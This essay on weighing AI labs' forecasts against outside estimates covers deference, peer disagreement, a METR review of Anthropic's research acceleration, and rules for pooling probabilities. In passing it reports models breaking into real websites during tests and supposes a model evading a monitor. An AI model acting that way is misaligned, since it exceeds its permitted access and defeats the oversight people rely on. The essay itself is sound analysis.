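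The first difference is how many forecasts researchers can score. Chudik and Martínez García had 318, and the ranking of the Fed and its rivals still changed from one period to another. Nobody has a comparable series from an AI lab. Labs also change their methods and models every few months, so a lab's good record in 2025 may be weak evidence of its accuracy in 2027. To build a record, a lab could adapt the Fed's five-year rule by depositing its numerical forecasts with an outside body and letting it publish them after a delay, when they would no longer help competitors. Five years would be far too long for AI, but one year might be enough.

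Catastrophes provide even less feedback, and the shuttle is a better comparison for them than central banking. Labs can't wait for a series of disasters to test their estimates, so they have to learn from smaller failures. Anthropic, for example, discovered that its models had broken into real websites during tests. The lack of serious harm is somewhat reassuring, as it was with the shuttle's eroded seals, but it doesn't explain why the safeguards failed or show that the next failure would be harmless.

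AI insiders also help cause the outcomes they forecast. A lab that predicts an automated researcher by a certain date can buy more computing power or move staff to the project if work falls behind schedule, so its forecast is partly a statement of intent. Outsiders should take that intent seriously without treating it as evidence that the technical problem is easy. The Fed's experience suggests that a lab would lose some of its forecasting advantage if it told outsiders its plans, such as how much computing power it will use and when it intends to start training. A government could ask for this information even where a lab has good reasons to keep its research methods secret.

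Insiders can also be overconfident because they control some of what affects the outcome. The Fed sets interest rates but doesn't directly control inflation, and NASA's managers controlled the launch schedule but not how a booster seal would behave. A lab can decide when to release a model without knowing whether the model's safeguards will work. When a lab's risk estimate depends on a promise, such as a plan to add monitoring before release, an outsider should ask how often the lab has kept similar promises on time.

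## When to defer, and on which part of the question

A government that has examined a lab's estimate and an outside one could adopt whichever looks more reliable. Deferring this way improves the government's own estimate when the chosen source has evidence the government lacks, weighs it at least as well as the government would, and reports its conclusion honestly. The government must also not have counted that source's opinion already.

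The people with the most evidence about a risk are often not the people best at interpreting it. The philosopher Ned Hall (2004), in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance*, distinguishes "database experts", who have more information, from "analyst experts", who are better at working out what information implies. A lab with unreleased test results is mainly a database expert, and a superforecaster is mainly an analyst expert. When they disagree, giving the superforecaster the lab's results may be better than choosing between their estimates.

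Complete deference makes sense only if the source knows everything relevant that the person deferring knows. Suppose a trade official knows, but a lab does not, that new export rules will delay the lab's chips by six months. Adopting the lab's estimated launch date would ignore that knowledge. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) describes adopting instead the estimate the expert would give if she also had the extra information. The official can ask the lab how delays of three, six and twelve months would change its estimate, without revealing which one is coming.

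The same opinion can also reach a government by more than one route. If an official's starting estimate came from a briefing that quoted the lab, moving it further toward the lab's estimate counts the lab's opinion twice.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two equally capable people examine the same evidence and disagree. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so neither has reason to blame the other for the mistake. Christensen concludes that each should become about equally confident in the two answers. Under Elga's general rule, each person asks what chance they would have given themselves, beforehand, of being right in a disagreement like this.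 Between equals, the answer is usually one half. Philosophers call this view conciliation.

Conciliation allows a person to discount some answers. If the friend says $450, more than the whole bill, the first person can discount it because they would have said beforehand that anyone giving such an answer had probably made a mistake. But Christensen requires the reasons for distrust to be independent of the disputed reasoning. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 may discount a lab's staff because their earlier forecasts failed or because they own shares, but not because they expect AGI in 2028, since that assumes she is right.

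Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, objects that conciliation neglects the evidence that the people who disagree started with. Suppose a set of test results supports a 20% chance of some danger. One reviewer reads them correctly and says 20%, while an equally good colleague misreads them and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the correct reading counts no more than the mistake. Kelly thinks the results should still count, so the reviewer who read them correctly should move less. Conciliationists reply that the colleague also believes he read them correctly, so he would follow the same advice and stay near 80%.

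Kelly's approach works best when people can re-examine the evidence. Readers of METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic mostly can't, because the company redacted so much of it. They have to weigh the judgments of the people who saw the evidence, and where those people disagreed, conciliation is the only option.

Economists have a stronger result. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update perfectly by Bayes' rule must give an event the same probability once their figures are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence, because each figure reveals something about the evidence behind it. If a lab says 80% and a panel says 20%, each learns that the other has seen something unexpected,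 revises, and announces a new figure. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis, showed that this exchange ends in agreement when each side's evidence can take only finitely many forms.

Labs and outside forecasters don't meet these assumptions. They start with different priors about how fast technology can change, nobody updates perfectly, and each side suspects the other of distorting its figures. A phrase like "very low risk" doesn't specify a probability. The theorem can still help diagnose a disagreement. If each side knows the other's figure and neither changes its own, at least one assumption has failed, and the two can try to find out which.

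A lab and a panel that exchange only probabilities can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose two people each see a different fair coin land, and the question is whether the coins match. Each says 50% whatever she has seen, so they agree immediately, though they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw.

### What people do with advice

People usually defer too little. In the experiments in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), participants answered questions, saw someone else's answers, and could then revise their own. They gave their own opinions more weight than the advice. They also judged their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. People know the reasons for their own answers but not for the adviser's, which may partly explain why they discount advice.

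In studies like these, people typically give advice about 30% of the weight. If the adviser is equally accurate and makes independent errors, the best weight is 50%. If one person's answer has a squared error of 1, a weight of 50% reduces it to 0.50 and a weight of 30% reduces it to 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²). Someone who always gave advice a weight of 30% would therefore lose little accuracy.

But Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that the average weight combines two habits. People often choose one of the two answers outright, usually their own, and at other times they average the two. Someone who ignores advice 40% of the time and averages the rest also gives it 30% weight overall, but her squared error is 0.70. Most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

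Choosing one source beats averaging the two when one is much more accurate and people can tell which. Choosing also does better when the sources tend to make the same mistakes, because averaging then cancels less of the error. The table shows how often a person must pick the better source to beat a simple average on squared error, assuming that neither source is consistently too high or too low.

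| Typical error of the worse source | Needed if errors are independent | Needed if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the better one's | Averaging always wins | 85% |
| 2 times | 92% | 75% |
| 3 times | 81% | 72% |

An official choosing between a lab's ten-year forecast and a panel's will rarely be 92% sure which is better. The choice is easy on a few questions, such as the score on a test the lab has already run, because the lab can look up the result and the panel has to guess it.

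### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what insiders can add. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and, Brinsa reports, had not asked to.

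The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include. When METR includes models from every developer, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

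Most of the team accepted the headline estimate of doubled progress, which covers only well-specified tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They also used evidence they could not publish, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

The case for acceleration was weaker from public models alone. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at these could see a single jump with Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus line, and otherwise no change of pace. But when METR placed internal models on the timeline by the day most employees could use them, the newest ones continued the faster trend. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

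dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a milder jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. On this reading, some of the past year's gain came from a one-off increase in model size.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts METR's explanation more than its measurement. Public scores already show Anthropic's trend steepening in late 2025, but OpenAI's trend became roughly twice as steep in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because AI agents were still too weak. Anthropic may have gained from the same training method a year later.

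METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and its guess that AI accounts for about 80% applies only as of October 2026. But Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% estimate. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders can partly check the pace of progress against public scores, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgment about the cause.

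### How the forecasters moved

Most outsiders had expected much less than METR found (Greenblatt's figure was 1.15 to 1.3), and Mowshowitz thinks METR's own team was surprised. Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of anyone at the AI Futures Project, and in August he gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After the report, the whole group moved to 2027.

Lifland and colleagues reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. They also took their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave February 2027.

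Most of the new information in these results came from Anthropic, directly or through METR, so they don't amount to four independent confirmations. An official who has already adopted METR's estimate shouldn't treat the group's agreement as new evidence about Anthropic's pace. The February date also comes from the small share of simulated futures to which the model had assigned a low probability, and the group had not settled why the model was wrong.

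A surprise like this should still change how much a forecaster trusts her model. Suppose she put 80% of her confidence in her usual model and 20% in one that predicts faster progress. The observed speed-up had a 4% chance under her usual model and a 40% chance under the faster-progress one. Multiplying each model's share by that chance gives 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.080, so the faster-progress model's share should rise to 0.080 / (0.032 + 0.080), or about 71%. The shift should be smaller if METR's estimate may be wrong.

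Mowshowitz (2026) moved less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also noted that when progress is speeding up, small changes in the acceleration can shift the date a lot.

### Whether outsiders should have moved earlier

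Mowshowitz also thinks the big revisions came months late. People at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their work, so he thinks METR's finding should have been expected.

The argument has a sound basis in probability. A forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold after some future report, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose that in September she saw a 60% chance that METR would find that progress had doubled, which would raise her probability of an automated researcher by 2028 to 70%. Any other finding would lower it to 20%. Her probability in September should already have been 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. If it was 25%, it didn't reflect her own expectations about the report.

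In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be improving itself recursively by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said that AI was already accelerating AI development and that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In late September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

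The usual objection is that such statements are easy to make. Tom's Hardware notes that the June figures were self-reported and unaudited, and came days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Insiders had also been wrong before. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, which did not happen across the industry.

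How far a statement should move a listener depends on how likely the speaker was to make it if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled. She thinks a company preparing to sell shares would talk about dramatic acceleration 90% of the time if progress had doubled and 60% of the time if it had not. The company's statement then multiplies her odds by only 1.5, which raises her estimate from 20% to 27%. If she thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it had not, METR's report multiplies her odds by eight, which raises her estimate from 20% to 67%. With assumptions like these, it was reasonable to pay little attention to the essay in June and a great deal to the review in November.

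Some sceptics also seem to have been right about the claim they rejected. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, as had earlier been suggested. Its author would have radically shortened his timelines if convinced. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold by May. In the simplest version of Cotra's model, algorithms supply half of progress, so they would have to improve 1.4 times as fast. Labour has a square-root effect, so this takes about a twofold gain in labour (1.4² = 1.96). The fourfold figure may well have been too high in the spring, even though progress then sped up more than its critics expected.

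Mowshowitz's complaint is stronger when it concerns specific measurements. An engineer's code output is weak evidence of how fast models improve, but a published speed-up of 1.5 describes nearly the same quantity that METR estimated, and an outsider could expect someone to check it. Anyone still estimating 1.2 in October needed a reason to think Anthropic had mismeasured its own progress. The AI Futures forecasts are less open to this criticism because the group made them in August, before the 1.5 figure appeared and when Anthropic was telling the public that the speed-up had not reached two.

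Outsiders also had evidence that didn't depend on trusting a lab. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited her January forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks about 24 hours long. By early March, METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months before it. The measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but it was a reason to take insiders' claims more seriously.

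Outsiders should judge lab announcements individually rather than believe them all because of this one case. The announcements that deserve the most weight give a number for a defined quantity, expose the company to a penalty if they are false, or work against its interests. A general statement that progress is astonishing does none of these, so it deserves less weight.

### Splitting the question

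The four conditions rarely hold for a whole question, but they often hold for part of it. In other fields, insiders did best on the near future and on matters inside their own organisations, which suggests the same division.

| Part of the question | Whose estimate to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present capabilities | The lab's | How well does an unreleased model do on a test of hacking? |
| Results in the next few months | The lab's, adjusted for its past delays | When will the next model finish training? |
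| Institutions, adoption and social response | Outsiders' | Will hospitals use the model, and will parliament restrict it? |
| Outcomes that depend on both | Neither alone | Will AI replace a tenth of a country's accountants by 2030? |

In the accountant example, suppose a lab's leaders put the probability at 50% and an outside panel puts it at 3%. The lab separately estimates an 80% chance that AI will be able to do the work by the end of 2027, and supports this with test results. The panel thinks that even if AI can do the work by then, there is only a 15% chance that firms will replace so many accountants by 2030, because of liability, licensing and slow procurement. If AI can't, the panel puts the chance at 1%. Using each side's estimates where it knows more, the lab's on capability and the panel's on adoption, gives 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 12%.

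Splitting the question into parts also explains the original disagreement. The panel's 3% implies that it gave the capability about a 14% chance, which it might not defend after seeing the lab's tests. The lab's 50% implies a 62% chance that firms would adopt the AI that quickly, but the lab has no special knowledge of accounting firms. Averaging 50% and 3% gives 26.5%, more than twice the estimate from combining the parts.

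Outsiders should make their forecasts conditional on the capability, as the panel does here. If they predict adoption without being told what the AI can do, their forecast will reflect their own view of its abilities rather than the lab's evidence. The lab's estimate should likewise state what it assumes about the outside world, such as a steady supply of chips and no new laws.

The hardest questions are those whose parts keep changing each other. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding is about research inside one company. Whether progress continues to speed up also depends on investors, chip supply and governments, and faster progress may provoke a political response. Insiders can estimate how fast research would go if nobody intervened, while outsiders are better placed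 to judge whether somebody will. Outsiders also need to know the lab's plans, however. Anthropic has said that it would slow or pause only if rival labs at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify, so its behaviour depends partly on theirs.

### What a high-access review changes

Reviewers' estimates should generally replace the lab's on the parts of the question that the reviewers could examine. METR saw much of Anthropic's evidence and had less to gain from any particular answer. An official who had been relying on "not yet by a factor of 2" should adopt METR's estimate of about two, along with its range of 1.3 to 3. She should not average the two figures as if they were independent, because both come largely from the same internal data.

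A reviewer may accept a lab's risk rating but doubt its claim about a threshold, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. An official can then adopt both conclusions, using the first to judge the present danger and the second to decide whether to prepare further safeguards.

The reviewers have authority only on what they saw. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR's report therefore does not support any claim Anthropic makes about that division. Access to a lab's records also doesn't give reviewers special knowledge of how parliaments or employers will behave, so labs and policymakers should still rely on outsiders' estimates for that part of the question.

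Reviewers have interests too. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosure helps readers, but a reviewer who needs the next invitation is still under pressure. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to go public. A lab that expected an embarrassing finding could decide not to invite anyone, so a government should be wary of treating labs without a review as if they had passed one.

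Redaction is a reason to widen the range more than to change the central estimate. The public can check METR's doubling against the index scores and released models, which are also consistent with 1.4 or 1.6, but it has almost no evidence for checking the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. An official who can't see the full report might reasonably use a range of 50% to 90% for that share, and ask to see the redacted reasons before making a decision that depends on it.

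A review also goes out of date quickly. METR's estimate describes October 2026, and if Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, a six-month-old review misses about as much progress as the lab used to make in a year. Between reviews, a regulator could ask the lab to report each new internal model's index score and the date when most employees could use it. With that information, METR or anyone else the regulator trusted could check, without spending another eleven weeks inside the company, whether the faster trend had continued.

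## Combining the estimates into one number

Splitting a question usually leaves a part on which both the lab and outsiders have useful evidence. Suppose both answer the same question about that part, and the lab puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% and an outside panel at 10%. Established methods for combining these figures give answers from 0.5% to 18%, because they make different assumptions about the evidence behind each figure.

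### Three pooling rules

The simplest rule is a weighted average of the probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. The weights add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Equal weights give 6%, which is the right answer for someone who thinks one of the two estimates deserves complete trust but has no idea which.

A second rule averages the log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

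The lab's odds are 1:49 and the panel's are 1:9. With equal weights, the combined odds are 1:21, because 21 is the square root of 49 × 9. This is a probability of 4.5%. Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that, if both sources started from the same probability, someone whose evidence was as strong as the average of theirs would make this forecast.

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to probabilities near zero than averaging the probabilities does. In Neyman's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, another under the second, and neither finds it. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04% chance and splits the rest equally between the other two. Averaging the probabilities gives the third bed about 50%, although together they have almost ruled out the first two. Averaging the log-odds gives it about 95%.

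The same property lets one extreme figure dominate the result, so a lab that wanted a low combined estimate could get one by reporting a tiny probability. If the lab had reported 0.001% instead of 2%, the log-odds average with the panel's 10% would be 0.1%, while the plain average would be 5%.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises another objection. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log-odds separately for each outcome gives 32.5% each, a total of only 97.5%, whereas plain averages always add up to 100%. Rescaling the results fixes the total, but the answer for one outcome then depends on how the forecasters divided up the others.

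The Bayesian rule adds the log-odds and subtracts those of p₀, the probability that both sources started from before they saw their own evidence:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

The subtraction is necessary because both estimates already include the starting point, so adding them counts it twice. In odds, the example becomes 1/49 × 1/9, divided by the starting odds. A starting point of 5%, or odds of 1/19, gives odds of 19/441, or a probability of 4.1%. Other starting points give very different answers.

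| Shared starting point | Lab's evidence multiplies the odds by | Panel's evidence multiplies the odds by | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 11 | 18% |
| 2% | 1 | 5.4 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.39 | 2.1 | 4.1% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1 | 2% |

### Why the answer can be higher than both estimates

Estimates of 2% and 10% can combine to make 18% if both sides started from 1%, because both then found evidence of danger. Perhaps the lab saw its model evade a monitor in a test, which doubled the odds, and the panel studied how often companies' safeguards had failed, which multiplied them by 11. Someone who knew about both would have more reason to worry than either side alone. If both sides started from 5%, the lab's evidence was reassuring and the panel's was alarming, so the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out.

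The 18% is right only if the two bodies of evidence are independent. If the lab had published its test and the panel had read about it before answering, the panel's 10% would already include the lab's evidence, and the right answer would be 10%. If instead the lab knew everything the panel knew and also had its own test results, the right answer would be 2%.

The estimates alone don't show which case applies. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two people each see one flip land heads, and each gives a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. If they saw the same flip, the combined estimate is also two thirds. If they saw different flips, it is 75%. The Bayesian rule would give 80% in the second case, which is slightly too high because the rule assumes the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is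 known, and both flips still depend on the coin's bias.

When the evidence partly overlaps, a compromise is to start from p₀ and add only a fraction of each source's log-odds shift from p₀. With two sources, a fraction of one half gives the log-odds average, and a fraction of 1 gives the full Bayesian answer. In the example, a fraction of three quarters and a p₀ of 1% give 9.4%.

### Extremizing

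Pushing a pooled probability away from the middle is called extremizing. The usual method multiplies the log-odds by a factor a greater than 1, which is the same as this formula:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why crowd averages tend to be too close to 50%. Each member has only part of the evidence. Random errors near the ends of the scale are also lopsided, since someone who should say 90% can be at most 10 points too high but as much as 90 points too low.

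Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 yes-or-no questions from the first year of the geopolitical forecasting tournament, in which 1,973 people took part. For each question, they split the forecasters by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasts pooled | Best factor a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expertise, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher expertise, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
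| Lower expertise, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower expertise, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Groups with more expertise needed less extremizing, presumably because each member already had more of the available information. The gains are large, but Baron and colleagues chose each extremizing factor after seeing how the same questions turned out, so the gains would probably be smaller on new questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a one-parameter formula based on log-odds on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 people, and it also beat several common pooling rules.

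A factor derived from theory avoids fitting in hindsight. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) derives one that approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) tests their method on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, where it improved the Brier score of the log-odds average from 0.116 to 0.111. Pushing the forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", instead of from 50% improved the score to 0.106, though Sevilla notes that nobody could have known that share exactly in advance.

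The choice of starting point for extremizing matters most for rare events. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* for using the starting point that forecasters share. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is bolder than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%. In the accident example, the standard formula applies a factor of 1.73 from 50%, which turns the log-odds average of 4.5% into 0.5%. Applying the same factor from 1% gives 13%. The standard formula could therefore cut an estimate to a ninth of its value when the evidence justified almost tripling it.

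When several forecasts agree, the combined estimate should be higher or lower than the shared figure depending on where the forecasters started. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that someone who reads ten essays that each put the chance of transformative AGI within 20 years at about 20% should lower her own estimate, perhaps to 10% or 7%, if the essays draw on different sources. That follows if the essayists started near 50% and found evidence against it. If they started at 5% and separately found evidence in favour, she should go above 20%. Essays on AI timelines also tend to cite the same trends and surveys, which weakens the case for moving in either direction.

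Extremizing does harm when forecasters share most of their information or are already overconfident. In the models of Lichtendahl and colleagues, shared information reduces how much extremizing is best, and can make it better to move the average back toward the starting point. In later work, Baron and colleagues also found sets of forecasts for which the best extremizing factor was below 1. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), extremizing is likely to help when the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the whole group does. This condition is not met when a lab has read everything the panel has read and also has its own test results.

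Results on extremizing AI forecasts conflict. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, reports that averaging several runs and then extremizing the result made the system as accurate as superforecasters. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), multiplying the log-odds of averaged AI forecasts by 1.73 slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A factor's success with one group of forecasters is weak evidence that it will work for another.

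### Weights for dates and quantities

For a date or a quantity, the weights can come from past errors. If the sources' errors are independent and neither source is consistently too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average gives each source a weight proportional to the inverse of its error variance σ²:

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

McAndrew and colleagues credit Bates and Granger with formalising, in 1969, the search for weights that reduce the variance of the combined estimate. If the errors in the individual estimates are correlated, the best weights also depend on that correlation.

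Suppose a lab's last five models came out 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3 months later than it had predicted. An outside panel's dates for the same models were 2 months too early, exactly right, 2 months too early, 2 months too late and 2 months too late. The lab's dates were two months too early on average, so a user should first add two months to its next date. The squares of the lab's remaining errors add up to 4, and dividing by 4, one less than the number of forecasts, gives a variance of 1. The panel has no average bias, and its variance is 16/4, or 4. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives the lab 80% and the panel 20%. If the lab now predicts March 2027 and the panel predicts October, the lab's corrected date is May and the combined date is June.

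This method doesn't work if a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. The user can instead pool the sources' probabilities for several fixed dates.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Five forecasts are far too few to establish that the lab's estimate should get 80% of the weight. If the errors are normally distributed, the lab's and the panel's records are compatible with a best weight for the lab anywhere from 29% to 97%.

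Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages of forecasts beat combinations with carefully estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). The main explanation is that the estimated weights contain errors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises an analysis by Smith and Wallis showing that when the best weights are close to equal, these errors can reduce accuracy more than the better weights would improve it.

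The table gives the expected squared error of the combined forecast for two sources with independent, normally distributed errors. It leaves out any further error from correcting bias.

| True error variances | Best possible weights | Equal weights | Weights estimated from five past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.97 |

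With five past forecasts and equally good sources, estimating the weights makes the squared error 20% larger than using equal weights. Equal weights still do better when one source has twice the error variance of the other. Estimating them helps only when the sources differ a great deal, and a user with five forecasts can't be sure that they do. With 20 past forecasts, the increase in error for equally good sources falls to 5%.

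Longer records help only if the sources keep forecasting in the same way. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists sudden changes in the process being forecast as another reason fitted weights fail, and AI labs often change their models and methods. Users also can't easily test whether fitted weights are working. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy generally can't distinguish fitted weights from equal ones, because chance variation in the underlying forecasts hides the effect of the weights.

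Learned weights can work when there are plenty of resolved questions. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) used past results to set the weights on pairs of weaker AI forecasters. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the best pair beat the best single weak forecaster, even after the single forecaster's probabilities were recalibrated. A lab's risk team or a panel of economists can't answer thousands of test questions as AI systems can, so there is less data for setting their weights.

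Averaging also has a limit that better weights don't remove. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of geopolitical forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian methods also extract more of the information forecasters hold. Averaging a lab's 2% with a panel's 10% may cancel some random error, but it doesn't give the panel the lab's information.

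### Rules for when the overlap is unknown

Researchers in robust aggregation look for rules that do acceptably well even if the user doesn't know how the sources' evidence is related. They measure a rule by its regret, which is the gap between its expected squared error and that of someone who sees all the evidence and knows how it fits together. They try to keep this gap small in the worst case.

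Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) proved in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* that, without any assumptions, no rule for combining the estimates can guarantee a regret below 0.25. A user can guarantee a regret of 0.25 by ignoring both sources and always saying 50%. The worst case resembles the earlier example of two people who each see one coin and have to say whether the coins match.

Much better guarantees are possible if one source knows everything the other knows, or if their evidence is independent given the outcome. For independent evidence, Arieli and colleagues suggest using the plain average as a guess at the starting point, then applying the Bayesian rule. This guarantees a regret of at most 0.026, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. In the accident example, the guessed starting point is 6% and the answer is 3.4%. Adding more sources doesn't solve the problem of an unknown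 starting point, since Arieli and colleagues proved that the best possible guarantee rises back toward 0.25 as the number of independent experts grows.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) allows for outcomes that stay uncertain even with all the evidence, as most AI outcomes do. Its rule multiplies the log-odds of each of the two estimates by 0.585 and adds the results, where an average would multiply each by 0.5. The rule's worst-case regret is 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for the plain average, and the paper proves no rule can get below 0.0234.

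These guarantees are too loose for rare catastrophes. Chen and colleagues' rule combines estimates of 2% and 10% into 2.8%. If the true starting point was 1% and the evidence was independent, the correct answer was 18%. The squared gap is only about 0.024, which is within the guaranteed regret of 0.0255. That regret corresponds to a typical error of 16 percentage points, which may be tolerable for a forecast near 50% but makes the guarantee almost useless for choosing between 2% and 18%.

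Neyman and Roughgarden instead assume that each extra expert's information adds less than the one before. They score a rule by the share of the possible improvement over the starting point that it is guaranteed to achieve. With two experts, picking one at random guarantees 50% and averaging guarantees 71%, which they prove is the most any rule can guarantee when the starting point is unknown. If the user knows the starting point, averaging and then extremizing away from it guarantees 76%.

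A user with a detailed record of both sources could do more. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated experts and three equally common types of case, A, B and C. The first expert can't tell A from B and gives both 30%, but gives C 70%. The second can't tell B from C and gives both 60%, but gives A 10%. Since A is 10% and A and B average 30%, B must be 50%. C is 70%. These combined forecasts are better than either expert's and still calibrated. But the calculation requires knowing each expert's forecast for every type of case, and no lab and panel share such a record.

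### A default without a track record

A user who has no track record for setting weights should average the log-odds with equal weights. For the lab's 2% and the panel's 10%, this gives 4.5%. This method has no parameters to estimate, and it scored better than the plain average on Sevilla's Metaculus questions (0.116 against 0.122, where lower is better). If the estimates differ by more than about tenfold, at least one source is probably badly wrong, and the plain average is safer because a single tiny figure can't dominate it.

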